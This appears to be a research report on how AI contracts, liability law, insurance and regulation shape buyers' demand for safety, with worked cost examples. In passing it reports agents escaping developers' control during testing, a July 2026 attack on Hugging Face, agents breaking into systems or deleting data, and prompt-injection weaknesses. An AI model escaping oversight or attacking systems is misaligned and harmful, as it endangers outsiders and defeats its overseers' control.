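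OpenAI went slightly further in its May 2025 services agreement, which it replaced in January 2026. It warranted that its services would match their documentation in all material respects, but it didn't promise accurate content. AWS also sells its services "as is".

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty of quality | None (November 2026) | Services match their documentation (May 2025) | None (June 2026) |
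| Liability cap | 12 months' fees (November 2026) | 12 months' fees (January 2026) | 12 months' fees for the service at fault (August 2026) |
| Indemnity for copyright claims over outputs | Yes, outside the cap (November 2026) | Yes (November 2026), outside the cap (May 2025) | Yes, outside the cap, for listed Amazon AI services (May 2026) |
| Notice of changes | No promise about model changes (November 2026) | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality (January 2026) | 12 months' notice before ending a material function, with exceptions (June 2026) |

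The caps apply to direct losses. All three companies also exclude liability for most indirect losses, such as lost profits, though OpenAI's 2025 agreement made exceptions for gross negligence and for breaches of its security commitments.

The promises about updates do little for safety. An update that made a model faster but easier to manipulate might not count as a loss of functionality. OpenAI's 2025 agreement did let customers leave if an update materially weakened overall security, but they had to give notice within five business days of the update, and a bank could easily need longer than that to discover the problem.

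Customers have few rights to information about safety. Anthropic's commercial terms require customers to report a compromised account promptly, but they don't require Anthropic to report safety incidents or give customers a right to audit its models. A separate addendum covers personal data. OpenAI's 2025 agreement let customers request its latest security audit reports once a year, but the reports don't cover how its models behave.

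The clauses that best protect people outside the contract restrict what customers can do. Anthropic's customers must follow its usage policy, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement barred its customers from bypassing safety measures. Either company can suspend a customer that breaks the rules.

Customers also take on much of the risk from agents. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, make customers responsible for overseeing its agents and for what those agents do on their behalf. AWS requires customers to indemnify it against other people's claims about their use of its services. So if a bank's agent broke into another company's computers and that company sued AWS, the bank would have to cover AWS's losses. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found similar clauses at the coding-tool companies Replit, Cursor and JetBrains.

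A purchase through a cloud platform can involve two sets of terms. AWS offers other companies' models on Bedrock under those companies' own terms, so a bank using Claude there has to rely on Anthropic for a copyright indemnity. That indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that a claim arises from combining Claude with someone else's technology, as a software vendor does when it turns the model into a bank's assistant.

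### How AI contracts differ from other software contracts

The best-known data on AI contracts comes from TermScout, which rates and certifies technology contracts. *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* (Mack, March 2025) compares a sample of AI vendors' contracts with contracts for software as a service (SaaS), which customers use online and usually pay for by subscription.

| Clause | AI vendors | SaaS generally |
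|---|---|---|
| Cap on the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Cap on the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warranty that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promise to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Right to use customer data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |
| Indemnity for intellectual property claims | 33% | Not given |

Mack doesn't give the number of AI contracts or explain how TermScout chose them. Xira describes Mack as TermScout's chief executive, so she has a commercial interest in showing that AI contracts need outside scrutiny. The sample clearly includes vendors whose terms differ from the largest developers' terms. Anthropic, for example, promises not to train models on its business customers' content.

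Judging by these numbers, liability caps seem to be ordinary software practice, while AI vendors seem to make unusually few promises about performance. Caps are also common in other data. Common Paper, which provides standard contracts, found that 96% of the SaaS agreements in its data capped liability at one times fees. ConductAtlas monitors the terms of 343 platforms, not all of which sell AI, and its *Aggregate liability cap at 12 months fees paid* reports this type of clause on 281 of them.

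Paying customers don't necessarily get better promises. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and Birhane, 2026) studied the consumer terms of six generative AI services and found that all six disclaimed assurances of quality for both free and paid users.

Large companies can negotiate their own terms, but they rarely publish them. The law firm article *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* reports that sophisticated buyers are pushing for performance warranties, audit rights and liability tied to results. Vendors resist some of these terms, but their position is slowly shifting in deals where AI does critical work. The biggest customers may therefore get more than the standard terms promise. This account is useful because it comes from people who see private contracts, but it doesn't include how many buyers succeed.

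### Why developers cover copyright but not wrong answers

Anthropic introduced its copyright indemnity for Claude API customers on January 1, 2024, according to an announcement quoted in Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification*. Similar cover has since spread to agents. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that AWS added three services to its list of indemnified services in August, including agents for security and for running software. AWS will defend a customer if one of these agents copies protected code, but has made no similar promise if an agent deletes the wrong database.

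One explanation is that copyright losses are easier to insure or absorb. Developers already have to defend their training data in court, so defending customers over the same data may add little legal work. Losses from wrong answers are harder to predict, because the same mistake could cost one customer nothing and another millions. Honigman's *AI Insurance Gap* reports that insurers are increasingly limiting or excluding AI losses, and asks what a vendor's indemnity is worth if no insurance backs it.

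This may explain why only a third of the vendors in TermScout's sample offered an indemnity for intellectual property, since small companies can't absorb large claims. The explanation is less convincing for the biggest developers, which have accepted the risk without a cap even though a single court ruling about training data could lead to claims against thousands of their customers at once.

Another explanation is that the customer controls how the model is used. The developer chooses the training data, which the customer can't inspect, but the customer chooses the task, the instructions and the agent's permissions. Anthropic's exclusions fit this explanation, since its indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's inputs or changes to the output. But developers also control some causes of bad behaviour, such as weak resistance to prompt injection. Resistance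 varied greatly between models in Gray Swan's tests, and a developer could promise a minimum level of it without accepting responsibility for everything a customer does.

The third explanation is bargaining power. ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026) says vendors typically refuse to warrant accuracy because AI is probabilistic. If bargaining power is the explanation, they can refuse because buyers sign anyway, whereas a corporate lawyer might have blocked a purchase that exposed the company to copyright lawsuits.

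Control seems to explain the exclusions best, and bargaining power best explains why contracts lack narrower promises about behaviour. Neither explanation is settled, because the contracts needed to test them are secret.

All three explanations concern losses the buyer could bear. A copyright owner can sue the bank. But if another of the developer's customers attacks a hospital, the hospital normally can't sue the bank, so the bank has no loss for the developer to cover.

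### Five percent of a $20 million loss

Suppose a company pays a developer $1 million a year under a contract that caps recovery at one year's fees, and an AI failure costs the company $20 million. The developer pays at most $1 million, and the company bears at least $19 million. The developer may pay less, because the contract excludes lost profits and the company must show that the developer broke a promise. Under AWS's terms, a customer that spends $1 million a year but only $80,000 on the service at fault could recover no more than $80,000.

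Suppose such a failure has a 2% chance of happening each year, and the developer could halve that chance with a fix that costs $80,000 a year. The fix reduces expected losses by 1% of $20 million, or $200,000, so it is worth doing. But it reduces the developer's expected payout by only 1% of $1 million, or $10,000, so the developer won't pay for it just to avoid damages.

The cap does even more to weaken the developer's incentive to limit the size of a failure. If better monitoring reduced the loss from $20 million to $5 million, the developer would still owe $1 million.

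One fix often protects many customers, which gives the developer more reason to make it. With nine similar customers, the same $80,000 fix would save the developer $90,000 in expected payouts. But the total expected saving would be $1.8 million, so a developer concerned only with damages would still reject such a fix if it cost between $90,000 and $1.8 million.

### When price or lost business makes up for the cap

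The company in the first case has a strong reason to pay for the fix, because halving the risk saves it 1% of $19 million, or $190,000 a year. The developer needs only $70,000 in extra fees to cover the fix, because it also saves $10,000 in damages. Both sides gain if the extra fees are between $70,000 and $190,000, so the cap doesn't prevent the fix.

The company has to believe the fix works, though. If it thinks the fix has only a one in three chance of working, it will pay at most about $63,000, and the developer won't do the work. A cap therefore matters most when the company has poor information about whether the fix works.

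Buyers can also get a higher cap by choosing a more expensive enterprise option, according to IAPP's *Contracting around AI*. Raising the cap in the example to $5 million would add $80,000 a year to the expected payout of a developer with a 2% risk, but only $40,000 to that of a developer with a 1% risk. The safer developer could therefore offer the higher cap for less, and buyers could infer something about its model from the offer. A developer that makes the fix would also save $50,000 under the higher cap, up from $10,000.

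National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) recommends a *supercap*, a higher limit on liability for specific harms such as data breaches or harm to third parties. The ordinary cap would still apply to routine disputes, which probably makes the supercap easier for a developer to accept.

A customer's threat to leave works differently, because the developer loses future business instead of paying damages. Suppose each customer brings the developer $400,000 in profit a year and would otherwise stay for five years, so that losing one costs $2 million, ignoring interest. If only the injured company left, the failure would cost the developer $3 million including damages. Halving the risk would then save $30,000 a year, which still isn't enough to pay for the $80,000 fix.

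If four customers of that size left, the failure would cost the developer $9 million and the fix would save it $90,000. So the threat of losing customers can make up for the cap if customers who weren't hurt also leave. Ramp's figures showed no large loss of customers after the July 2026 break-ins, but the victim was an outsider, and a failure that hurt a paying customer would probably worry other customers more.

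### Clauses that would reward safety

A contract can also tie payment to test results, so the developer gains from safety before anyone gets hurt. ThoughtRiver suggests a clause with agreed performance benchmarks. If results fall more than 10% short and the supplier doesn't fix the problem within 30 days, the customer can end that part of the service and get a refund. Mack suggests service credits or retraining the model as remedies. EPIC (2026), an insurance broker, recommends measurable accuracy targets because a promise of zero errors is unrealistic.

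Suppose a bank pays $250,000 a quarter for an agent and tests it on 300 tasks each quarter. If the agent makes more than three serious mistakes, the bank gets a 10% credit, or $25,000. An agent that makes serious mistakes on 2% of tasks would fail this test about 85% of the time and cost the developer about $85,000 a year in credits. An agent that makes them on 0.5% of tasks would fail about 7% of the time and cost the developer about $6,500 a year. Reducing the rate from 2% to 0.5% would save the developer about $79,000 a year, even if no mistake caused a large loss.

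The test can also give the wrong result. The developer of the better agent would wrongly pay a credit in about 1 of every 15 quarters, and the worse agent would pass in about 1 of every 7. Using more tasks would make the result fairer but cost more to check. The bank would need to keep its tasks private, and the developer would want an independent party to settle disputes about what counts as a mistake.

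Renewal could also depend on retesting. The bank would test each new version before switching to it and could end the contract without penalty if the version failed. National Law Review recommends letting customers run their own attacks on the system before launch and end the contract after a safety failure. Its *Contract Architecture* (2026) also suggests a right to end the contract after a data breach. ThoughtRiver's sample clause requires notice within 24 hours of an incident, including a materially inaccurate output that has misled someone. Its proposed compromise keeps 24 hours for security breaches but allows 48 to 72 hours for inaccurate outputs, which take longer to investigate.

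Most published material on safety promises in AI contracts is advice or model wording, and signed contracts that tie the fee or renewal to safety tests are hard to find. TermScout's *What Buyers Actually Want to Know About Your AI Terms* says that some sophisticated buyers and vendors agree on bias testing before launch and continued monitoring, but it names no contracts. TermScout's *The 2026 Contract Trust Report* (2026) finds that AI clauses moved during 2025 from separate addenda into core sections such as audit rights and performance obligations. This suggests that lawyers are taking the clauses more seriously, but the promises may not be stronger.

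The clearest safety condition in the standard terms applies to the customer. OpenAI's copyright indemnity for outputs doesn't apply if the customer disabled or ignored relevant filtering or safety features. AWS has a similar exclusion for customers that fail to enable available filters. ConductAtlas' *Generative AI indemnification exclusions* shows AWS's list of exclusions still in force in early October 2026. These clauses give customers a financial reason to use existing safety features, but give developers little reason to improve them.

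### How much buyers can demand

Buyers' negotiating position seems to have improved slightly across the software market. Common Paper found that liability caps of half a year's fees, which favour the vendor, fell from 7% of SaaS agreements in 2024 to 2.5% in 2026. But the usual cap was still one year's fees, so even stronger buyers seldom got more.

OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS all cap their liability at 12 months' fees, so a small buyer can't avoid the cap by switching among them. Anthropic can also change its standard terms with 30 days' notice, and AWS can change its terms by posting a new version online. Large buyers have more influence, but Ramp's data suggest that only a few are big enough to matter much to a developer. Promises in large buyers' private contracts would help other buyers only if the developer met them by improving the model they all share.

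Switching costs limit large buyers' bargaining power too. Suppose a rival developer offers the fix from the earlier example at no extra charge, so switching would save the company $190,000 a year. If rewriting instructions and retesting everything costs $300,000, the move pays for itself in about 19 months. A company that expects to replace the system within a year can't credibly threaten to leave.

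Spending commitments further weaken a customer's threat to leave. OpenAI's 2025 agreement made any unpaid minimum commitment due immediately on termination, unless the customer was leaving because OpenAI had broken the contract. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, customers still couldn't cancel minimum commitments under the January 2026 version, except where the law requires otherwise. If the company still owed $500,000, leaving would cost it $800,000 and take more than four years to pay off. Before signing, while it was still free to choose another developer, the company could avoid this by negotiating a right to leave after a failed safety test.

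Buyers also have to choose which concessions to seek. Palantir, for example, pressed Anthropic to guarantee zero data retention, which would protect Palantir's data and its customers' data. A bank might similarly negotiate a higher liability cap or faster notice of breaches. If it instead asked for a promise that the model would refuse to help strangers build weapons, it might have to give up one of those protections for a clause that would save it almost no money.

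## How do liability and insurance change what buyers ask for?

A bank has little reason to bargain for a promise that protects a hospital unless the bank could have to pay for the hospital's losses. Liability law determines who pays for such losses, and insurance spreads the cost among many companies, so both can change which safety features a buyer wants. But in one simple case, it makes no difference who is liable.

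### When liability makes no difference

In *Products Liability Insurance, Moral Hazard, and Contributory Negligence*, Higgins traces the economics of liability to Ronald Coase's argument that liability rules don't affect how people use resources if bargaining costs nothing. Koichi Hamada made a related argument about dangerous products in 1976. Suppose an accident would cost the buyer $L$ and nobody else anything, and that the developer's safety spending, $s$, makes the chance of an accident $r(s)$. The full price of an AI agent is then

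$$P = p + s + r(s)L$$

where $p$ is what the agent costs to supply without any safety work. Buyers who know the risk will compare full prices, so competing developers choose whatever $s$ makes $P$ lowest.

Let $p$ be 50, let an accident cost the buyer 100, and let its probability be $1/(1+s)$, as in the earlier accident example. The best $s$ is 9. If the buyer bears the loss, the agent sells for 59 and the buyer expects to lose 10 in accidents, for a total of 69. If the developer has to compensate the buyer, it charges 69. Safety and the total cost are the same in both cases.

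The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* concludes that product liability law has no useful function in a perfect market with fully informed consumers. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) question its value in real markets too. They argue that lost sales and safety regulation already push firms to make products safer, and that getting a dollar to a victim takes more than a dollar in legal expenses on average. They therefore think product liability is often unwarranted for widely sold products, though it may be worth having where market forces and regulation are weak. AI failures that buyers can't see, or that hurt other people, seem to fit that exception.

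### When it does matter

Hamada's result fails if buyers misjudge the risk, as Michael Spence pointed out in 1977. If buyers think accidents are a quarter as likely as they are, they value safety as though an accident cost 25, and a developer that isn't liable spends only 4. The true full price rises to 74. A liable developer would spend 9, because it pays for accidents at their actual rate and buyers see that cost in the price. A liability cap in the contract can undo this by moving most of the loss back to the buyer.

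It also fails when the harm falls on outsiders. In the original accident example, the buyer bore 25 of the 100 units of harm and spent 4 on safety. Suppose a new law lets some of the injured outsiders recover their losses from the buyer, raising the buyer's share to 64. The buyer's best level of safety spending, $s$, now satisfies $(1+s)^2 = 64$, so $s$ rises to 7 and the chance of an accident falls from 20% to 12.5%.

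| Harm the buyer pays for | Safety spending | Chance of an accident | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 20% | 24 |
| 64 | 7 | 12.5% | 19.5 |
| 100 | 9 | 10% | 19 |

The law achieves nine-tenths of the possible benefit even though outsiders still bear more than a third of the harm. Courts can therefore improve safety substantially without making companies pay for all the harm.

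The third problem is that some companies have too little money to pay for the harm they cause. Lawyers call these companies *judgment-proof*. A buyer with only 36 to lose would spend 5 on precautions, even if a court could hold it liable for 64. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes a small offsetting effect. Precautions are effectively cheaper for such a company because it might have lost the money in court anyway, though this matters little when accidents are rare.

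One remedy is to make the developer pay whatever the buyer can't. The buyer would still risk 36 and the developer would risk the other 28, so together they would again have 64 at stake. A competitive developer would then spend 7 and include its expected payouts in the price. This remedy is particularly relevant to misuse, because a criminal who attacks a hospital with an AI model will probably never pay for the damage. The price of AI will include that harm only if the law makes the developer pay for it.

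### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets people claim compensation for some kinds of harm caused by a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, even when customers access it through the cloud. The European Parliament's summary says the Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

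Only natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies, have a right to compensation, and only for certain losses:

| Loss caused by a defective AI product | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A patient's injury from a wrong dose | Yes |
| The cost of recovering private photographs that an agent deleted | Yes |
| Savings lost through bad financial advice | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A job lost to a biased hiring tool | No, because discrimination alone doesn't count |
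| A bank's own deleted records | No, because the data is for professional use |
| Damage to a hospital's computers | No, because the property is for professional use |

A bank therefore gains no new right against its AI supplier, and its customers gain no new right to claim for the errors they are most likely to suffer, such as an invented fee. In the hospital example, a patient injured because the computers failed might have a claim, but would have to show that the AI model was defective. A court would have to decide how much protection against criminals people are entitled to expect.

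The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court can presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence. It can also presume a defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The company can try to rebut either presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence may help developers whose models fail in ways nobody understands.

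A software vendor that builds a model into its product is liable as the manufacturer for defects in the model. The developer can also be liable, as the maker of a faulty component, and the injured person can recover full compensation from either. This gives the vendor a new reason to ask the developer for test results and advance notice of updates. The Irish law firm Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises life science companies to specify in their contracts who can change each safety-critical component, and to secure the information they would need to investigate a problem. Zero data retention may become less attractive to some buyers, since a company that keeps no records of its own has less evidence to defend itself with.

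The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that puts such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. If an open-weight model qualifies for the exemption, a vendor that builds on it has no developer to share the claim with. The vendor therefore has reason to test the model more carefully, or to count the extra risk as part of the model's cost.

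National laws implementing the EU directive are late. In June 2026, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that ten countries had published drafts and only Hungary had adopted its law. Five days before the deadline, Ireland hadn't published a draft, though the responsible government department had indicated that Ireland would meet it, Matheson reports. Models already on the market stay under the old rules, but a substantial update can bring them under the new ones, so frequent releases should shorten the transition. In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on similar treatment for software and AI, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

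The EU had planned a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to sue over AI harms where someone was at fault. The European Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026), so claims for financial loss or discrimination still depend mainly on each country's own law.

### Air Canada, Workday and OpenAI

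North American courts have dealt with these questions case by case. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a passenger relied on the airline's chatbot, which wrongly said they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages.

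That ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was trivial. But a chatbot can repeat an error to thousands of people, so a company that expects to pay for its chatbot's mistakes has more reason to buy a reliable one. The ruling made the company that deployed the chatbot bear a customer's loss, and buyers already care most about harm to themselves.

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a software vendor can be liable along with the employer that uses its product. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's tools for screening job applicants discriminated against him by race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, the judge let the age claims proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants can join. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate. If the agency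 theory succeeds, vendors will have their own reason to demand bias tests from the companies whose models they use.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, a victim outside OpenAI's contracts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

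The state claims that OpenAI broke a law against unfair competition and created a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI had told the state it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state's claims are still allegations.

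California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, that would be $200,000 per defendant, far too little to affect a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, but the state's other requests probably matter more. It wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a court to order changes to how the company works. Such an order could force OpenAI to spend more on safety even if no customer asked.

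Other plaintiffs are suing developers over harm to people who never negotiated a contract. At least eight American states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged effects on children and other users, the Associated Press reports. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Wolf River Electric, a solar company, wants more than $110 million from Google because an AI summary in its search results described a nonexistent state lawsuit against Wolf River. If such claims succeed, developers will have to pay for some of the harm to outsiders, and they could then pass that cost on to all their customers.

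### How an insurer could put a price on safety

An insurer has to estimate how often a company's AI will cause a loss. If the estimate is good, the premium gives the company the information that most buyers lack. Suppose the company in the accident example, which is liable for 64 units of harm, is charged a premium equal to its expected loss. With safety spending of 4, the premium is 64/5, or 12.8. With spending of 7, it is 64/8, or 8. Spending 3 more on safety saves 4.8 in premiums, so the company buys the extra safety.

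If the insurer can't observe safety spending and charges everyone the same, the company gains nothing by spending on safety, so it spends nothing. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Insurers can reduce it by making the company bear part of the loss, called a deductible. A deductible of 16 would raise the company's spending to 3, still well below 7.

Trout's article examines when insurers do enough to outweigh moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but the company didn't fund the research. He finds that compulsory insurance can help with judgment-proof firms, because they must pay premiums now for damage they could never afford to cover later. Studies of environmental accidents support this. He expects insurers to add little where buyers already punish unsafe products, and most where an accident would be very large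 and hurt outsiders.

Tests could help an insurer set its prices. Suppose a bank's agent makes 50,000 transfers a year and each serious mistake costs £2,000. An agent that makes four such mistakes per 10,000 transfers would cost the bank £40,000 a year, and one that makes one per 10,000 would cost it £10,000. If the insurer adds 30% for its costs and profit, the premiums are £52,000 and £13,000. A bank required to buy insurance would then pay up to £39,000 a year more for the safer agent, without running any tests itself. The insurer could also use the same results for every bank that buys either agent.

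Some older markets have worked this way. Tomei and colleagues report that rising premiums led commercial property owners to install new roofs and make other improvements to get better rates. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how insurers' claims data helped anaesthetists develop safer methods, which lowered premiums and expanded the insurance market.

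Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, but the evidence is less encouraging. Tomei and colleagues say it rewards better security with lower premiums. But *Operational Agency* (2026) cites research showing that cyber insurers have struggled to identify which controls reduce risk most, even as their questionnaires have become more detailed. If insurers reward the wrong controls, buyers will ask for those controls too.

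### What insurers offer and what they exclude

Older insurance policies often neither mention AI nor exclude it, so they may unintentionally cover its mistakes. Insurers call this *silent cover*, and it accounts for more than 90% of insured AI risk, according to figures from the insurance broker Aon in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Under silent cover, as with the flat premium in the accident example, a company pays the same whether its agents are safe or unsafe.

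Insurers have started to withdraw cover for AI-related claims. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content). One removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising harms such as defamation. Another excludes only the advertising harms, and the third applies to finished products and work. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes a much broader exclusion, from the insurer Berkley, for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity".

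These exclusions may be less widespread than they sound. AI Central reports that AIG told a regulator it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) argues that many existing policies should still cover AI losses. For example, a policy for employment claims may cover discrimination by a hiring tool. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a step backwards and that it will advise clients to buy elsewhere if an insurer does so. Marsh represents the companies that buy insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover broad.

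Excluding AI from insurance coverage can strengthen demand for safety. In the accident example, a company with a flat premium and a deductible of 16 spent 3 on safety. Without coverage, it bears the full loss of 64 and spends 7, provided it could afford the loss. Some companies will use less AI instead. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders admitted slowing their use of AI because they worried about errors. A company that can't pay the full loss may just risk an accident, and the insurer would no longer compensate its victims.

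A few insurers offer specialist cover. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models, up to $50 million. Armilla tests a model before insuring it and may refuse to cover uses such as medical diagnosis, according to ABP Live's *Who Pays For AI Business Blunders?*. A company that needs Armilla's cover therefore has a strong reason to choose a model that will pass its tests.

Demand for such policies seems high, but most of the evidence comes from people who sell them. Trout and colleagues cite a report by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, in which over two-thirds of business leaders said they were willing to pay at least 10% more in premiums for dedicated AI cover. Like the surveys of AI buyers, this only measures what people said. Wanting insurance is also different from wanting safety, since a manager may want a policy so that the company can worry less about accidents.

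### AIUC-1

AIUC is trying to connect insurance to a safety standard. The company launched publicly in July 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). It developed the AIUC-1 standard and both certifies and insures agents, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. According to Insure Your Agent, an unsigned guide, a voice agent from ElevenLabs was the first deployment that an insurer covered on the basis of the standard.

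This arrangement gives AIUC a better incentive than TRUSTe had. TRUSTe paid nothing when a certified site cheated its visitors, whereas an insurer that certifies a dangerous agent may have to pay for the damage. But the insurer has no financial reason to test for harms it doesn't cover, and a start-up insurer that wants to grow quickly may accept risky customers at low prices. Trout lists underpricing to win market share as a known failure of insurers.

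The next step would be for insurers to charge lower premiums for better test results. Trout and colleagues recommend using test scores to set prices, but they say the industry still has to build such a system. The news reports on Munich Re and Armilla describe tests that companies face before they get cover, but mention no discount for a higher score. A pass mark gives developers a reason to reach the minimum, and a discount would also reward them for exceeding it.

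### Can insurers carry the risk?

An insurer normally relies on its customers' losses happening at different times. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. It expects about ten claims a year and gets more than 20 less than once every 500 years, so $20 million is nearly always enough. But if all 1,000 companies use the same AI model and a flaw makes them fail together, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. Its average loss is the same, but an insurer that had set aside only $20 million would go bankrupt if that happened.

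AI comes closer to the second case than most businesses do. Trout and colleagues report that three developers account for more than 80% of deployments. Aon's Kevin Kalinich, quoted by AI Central, thinks insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company, but he worries much more about a shared failure that produces thousands of claims.

Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers exclude losses from failures at the developer and charge extra for the remaining shared risk. This would keep insurers solvent but weaken insurance's effect on developers' safety budgets. If the bank's policy excludes flaws in the underlying model, its premium won't fall when the developer trains a safer one. The insurer would reward the bank for its own controls, such as spending limits and human approval. Insurers could instead cover such flaws up to a modest limit, so that a safer model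 would still lower the premium somewhat.

Insurers also have little data to work with. They usually set prices from years of claims, but Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so old claims soon become a poor guide. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers use tests of current models and share data on incidents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, 2026) proposes pricing insurance for each agent from a record of its actions. On 1,000 real records of software work, controls based on this method cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%.

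These replies are convincing for mistakes that happen often, such as a chatbot inventing a discount, but tests soon become unreliable for rarer mistakes. If an insurer ran 10,000 tests on each of the bank's two possible agents, it would expect four mistakes from one agent and one from the other, but there is about a one in eight chance that the worse agent would make no more mistakes than the better one. An insurer can't use tests of a few thousand tasks to price a catastrophe that might happen once in a century.

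Catastrophes are also too large for the policies on sale. Insurers that specialise in AI told The Wall Street Journal (republished by Hindustan Times) that the biggest developers may face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers profit if developers worry about liability, but even a much lower estimate would far exceed the available cover. Munich Re's $50 million would pay 0.5% of a $10 billion loss. The head of Testudo, another AI insurer, said that cover worth billions does not exist.

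Trout and colleagues think private insurers could eventually manage losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. For larger losses, they suggest government backstops and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens. Government help has a precedent in terrorism insurance, a market that collapsed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, freezing large construction projects and grounding airlines until the government stepped in. But Trout warns that the prospect of a bailout gives companies less reason to be careful. Trout and colleagues also acknowledge that no fund could compensate anyone for human extinction.

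Losses from criminal misuse are hard to insure at any size. An insurer can check a bank's controls, but it has little influence over a stranger who has an account with the same AI developer. The bank isn't liable for the stranger's attacks, so its premium gives it no reason to ask the developer for better protection against misuse.

Trout proposes insuring the developers instead, through a law requiring the few largest to buy cover for catastrophic accidents, preferably from a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. An insurer owned by a single developer would not satisfy the requirement. Because members of the mutual would help pay for each other's disasters, each would have a reason to insist that its rivals take precautions. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to form without government action. If one did form, its members would include the premiums in the price of their models, so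 customers would pay for the protection whether or not they had asked for it.

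## When does regulation make buyers demand more safety, and when does it backfire?

Most AI rules that affect buyers work less directly than compulsory insurance for developers. They place a duty on the company that uses an AI system, which then needs its supplier's help to meet it. For instance, a bank that must explain why it refused someone a loan has to know what its lending software took into account. If the software vendor doesn't know, it has to ask the developer of the underlying model.

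| Rules | Who has the duties | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Vendors, and companies that use their systems | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for regulated products |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Sellers and users of software that influences important decisions about people | January 2027 |
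| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | January 2027 |

### A lender's duties under the EU AI Act

The Act calls whoever supplies a model or system its *provider*, and whoever uses a system at work its *deployer*. If a bank buys lending software built on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the model's provider, the software vendor is the system's provider, and the bank is the deployer.

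The AI Act's high-risk uses include assessing creditworthiness, recruitment and pricing life insurance. The vendor of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works and make it suitably accurate, robust and secure. A bank that uses the system must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. The oversight duty survived this year's changes to the Act, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

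The vendor needs to know something about the model to do its part, so the Act requires developers to give vendors technical information. Developers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must test for large-scale risks and reduce them, which could protect people who have nothing to do with the bank.

A bank's customer service assistant isn't on the high-risk list, so the bank mainly has to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. It may therefore ask detailed questions about a model it uses for lending and very few about the same model on its help desk.

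A buyer can also take on a vendor's duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, says this happens when a company puts its own brand on another company's system, substantially modifies it or repurposes it for a high-risk use. A bank that adapts a general assistant to score loan applications would need much more from the developer than a bank that buys finished lending software.

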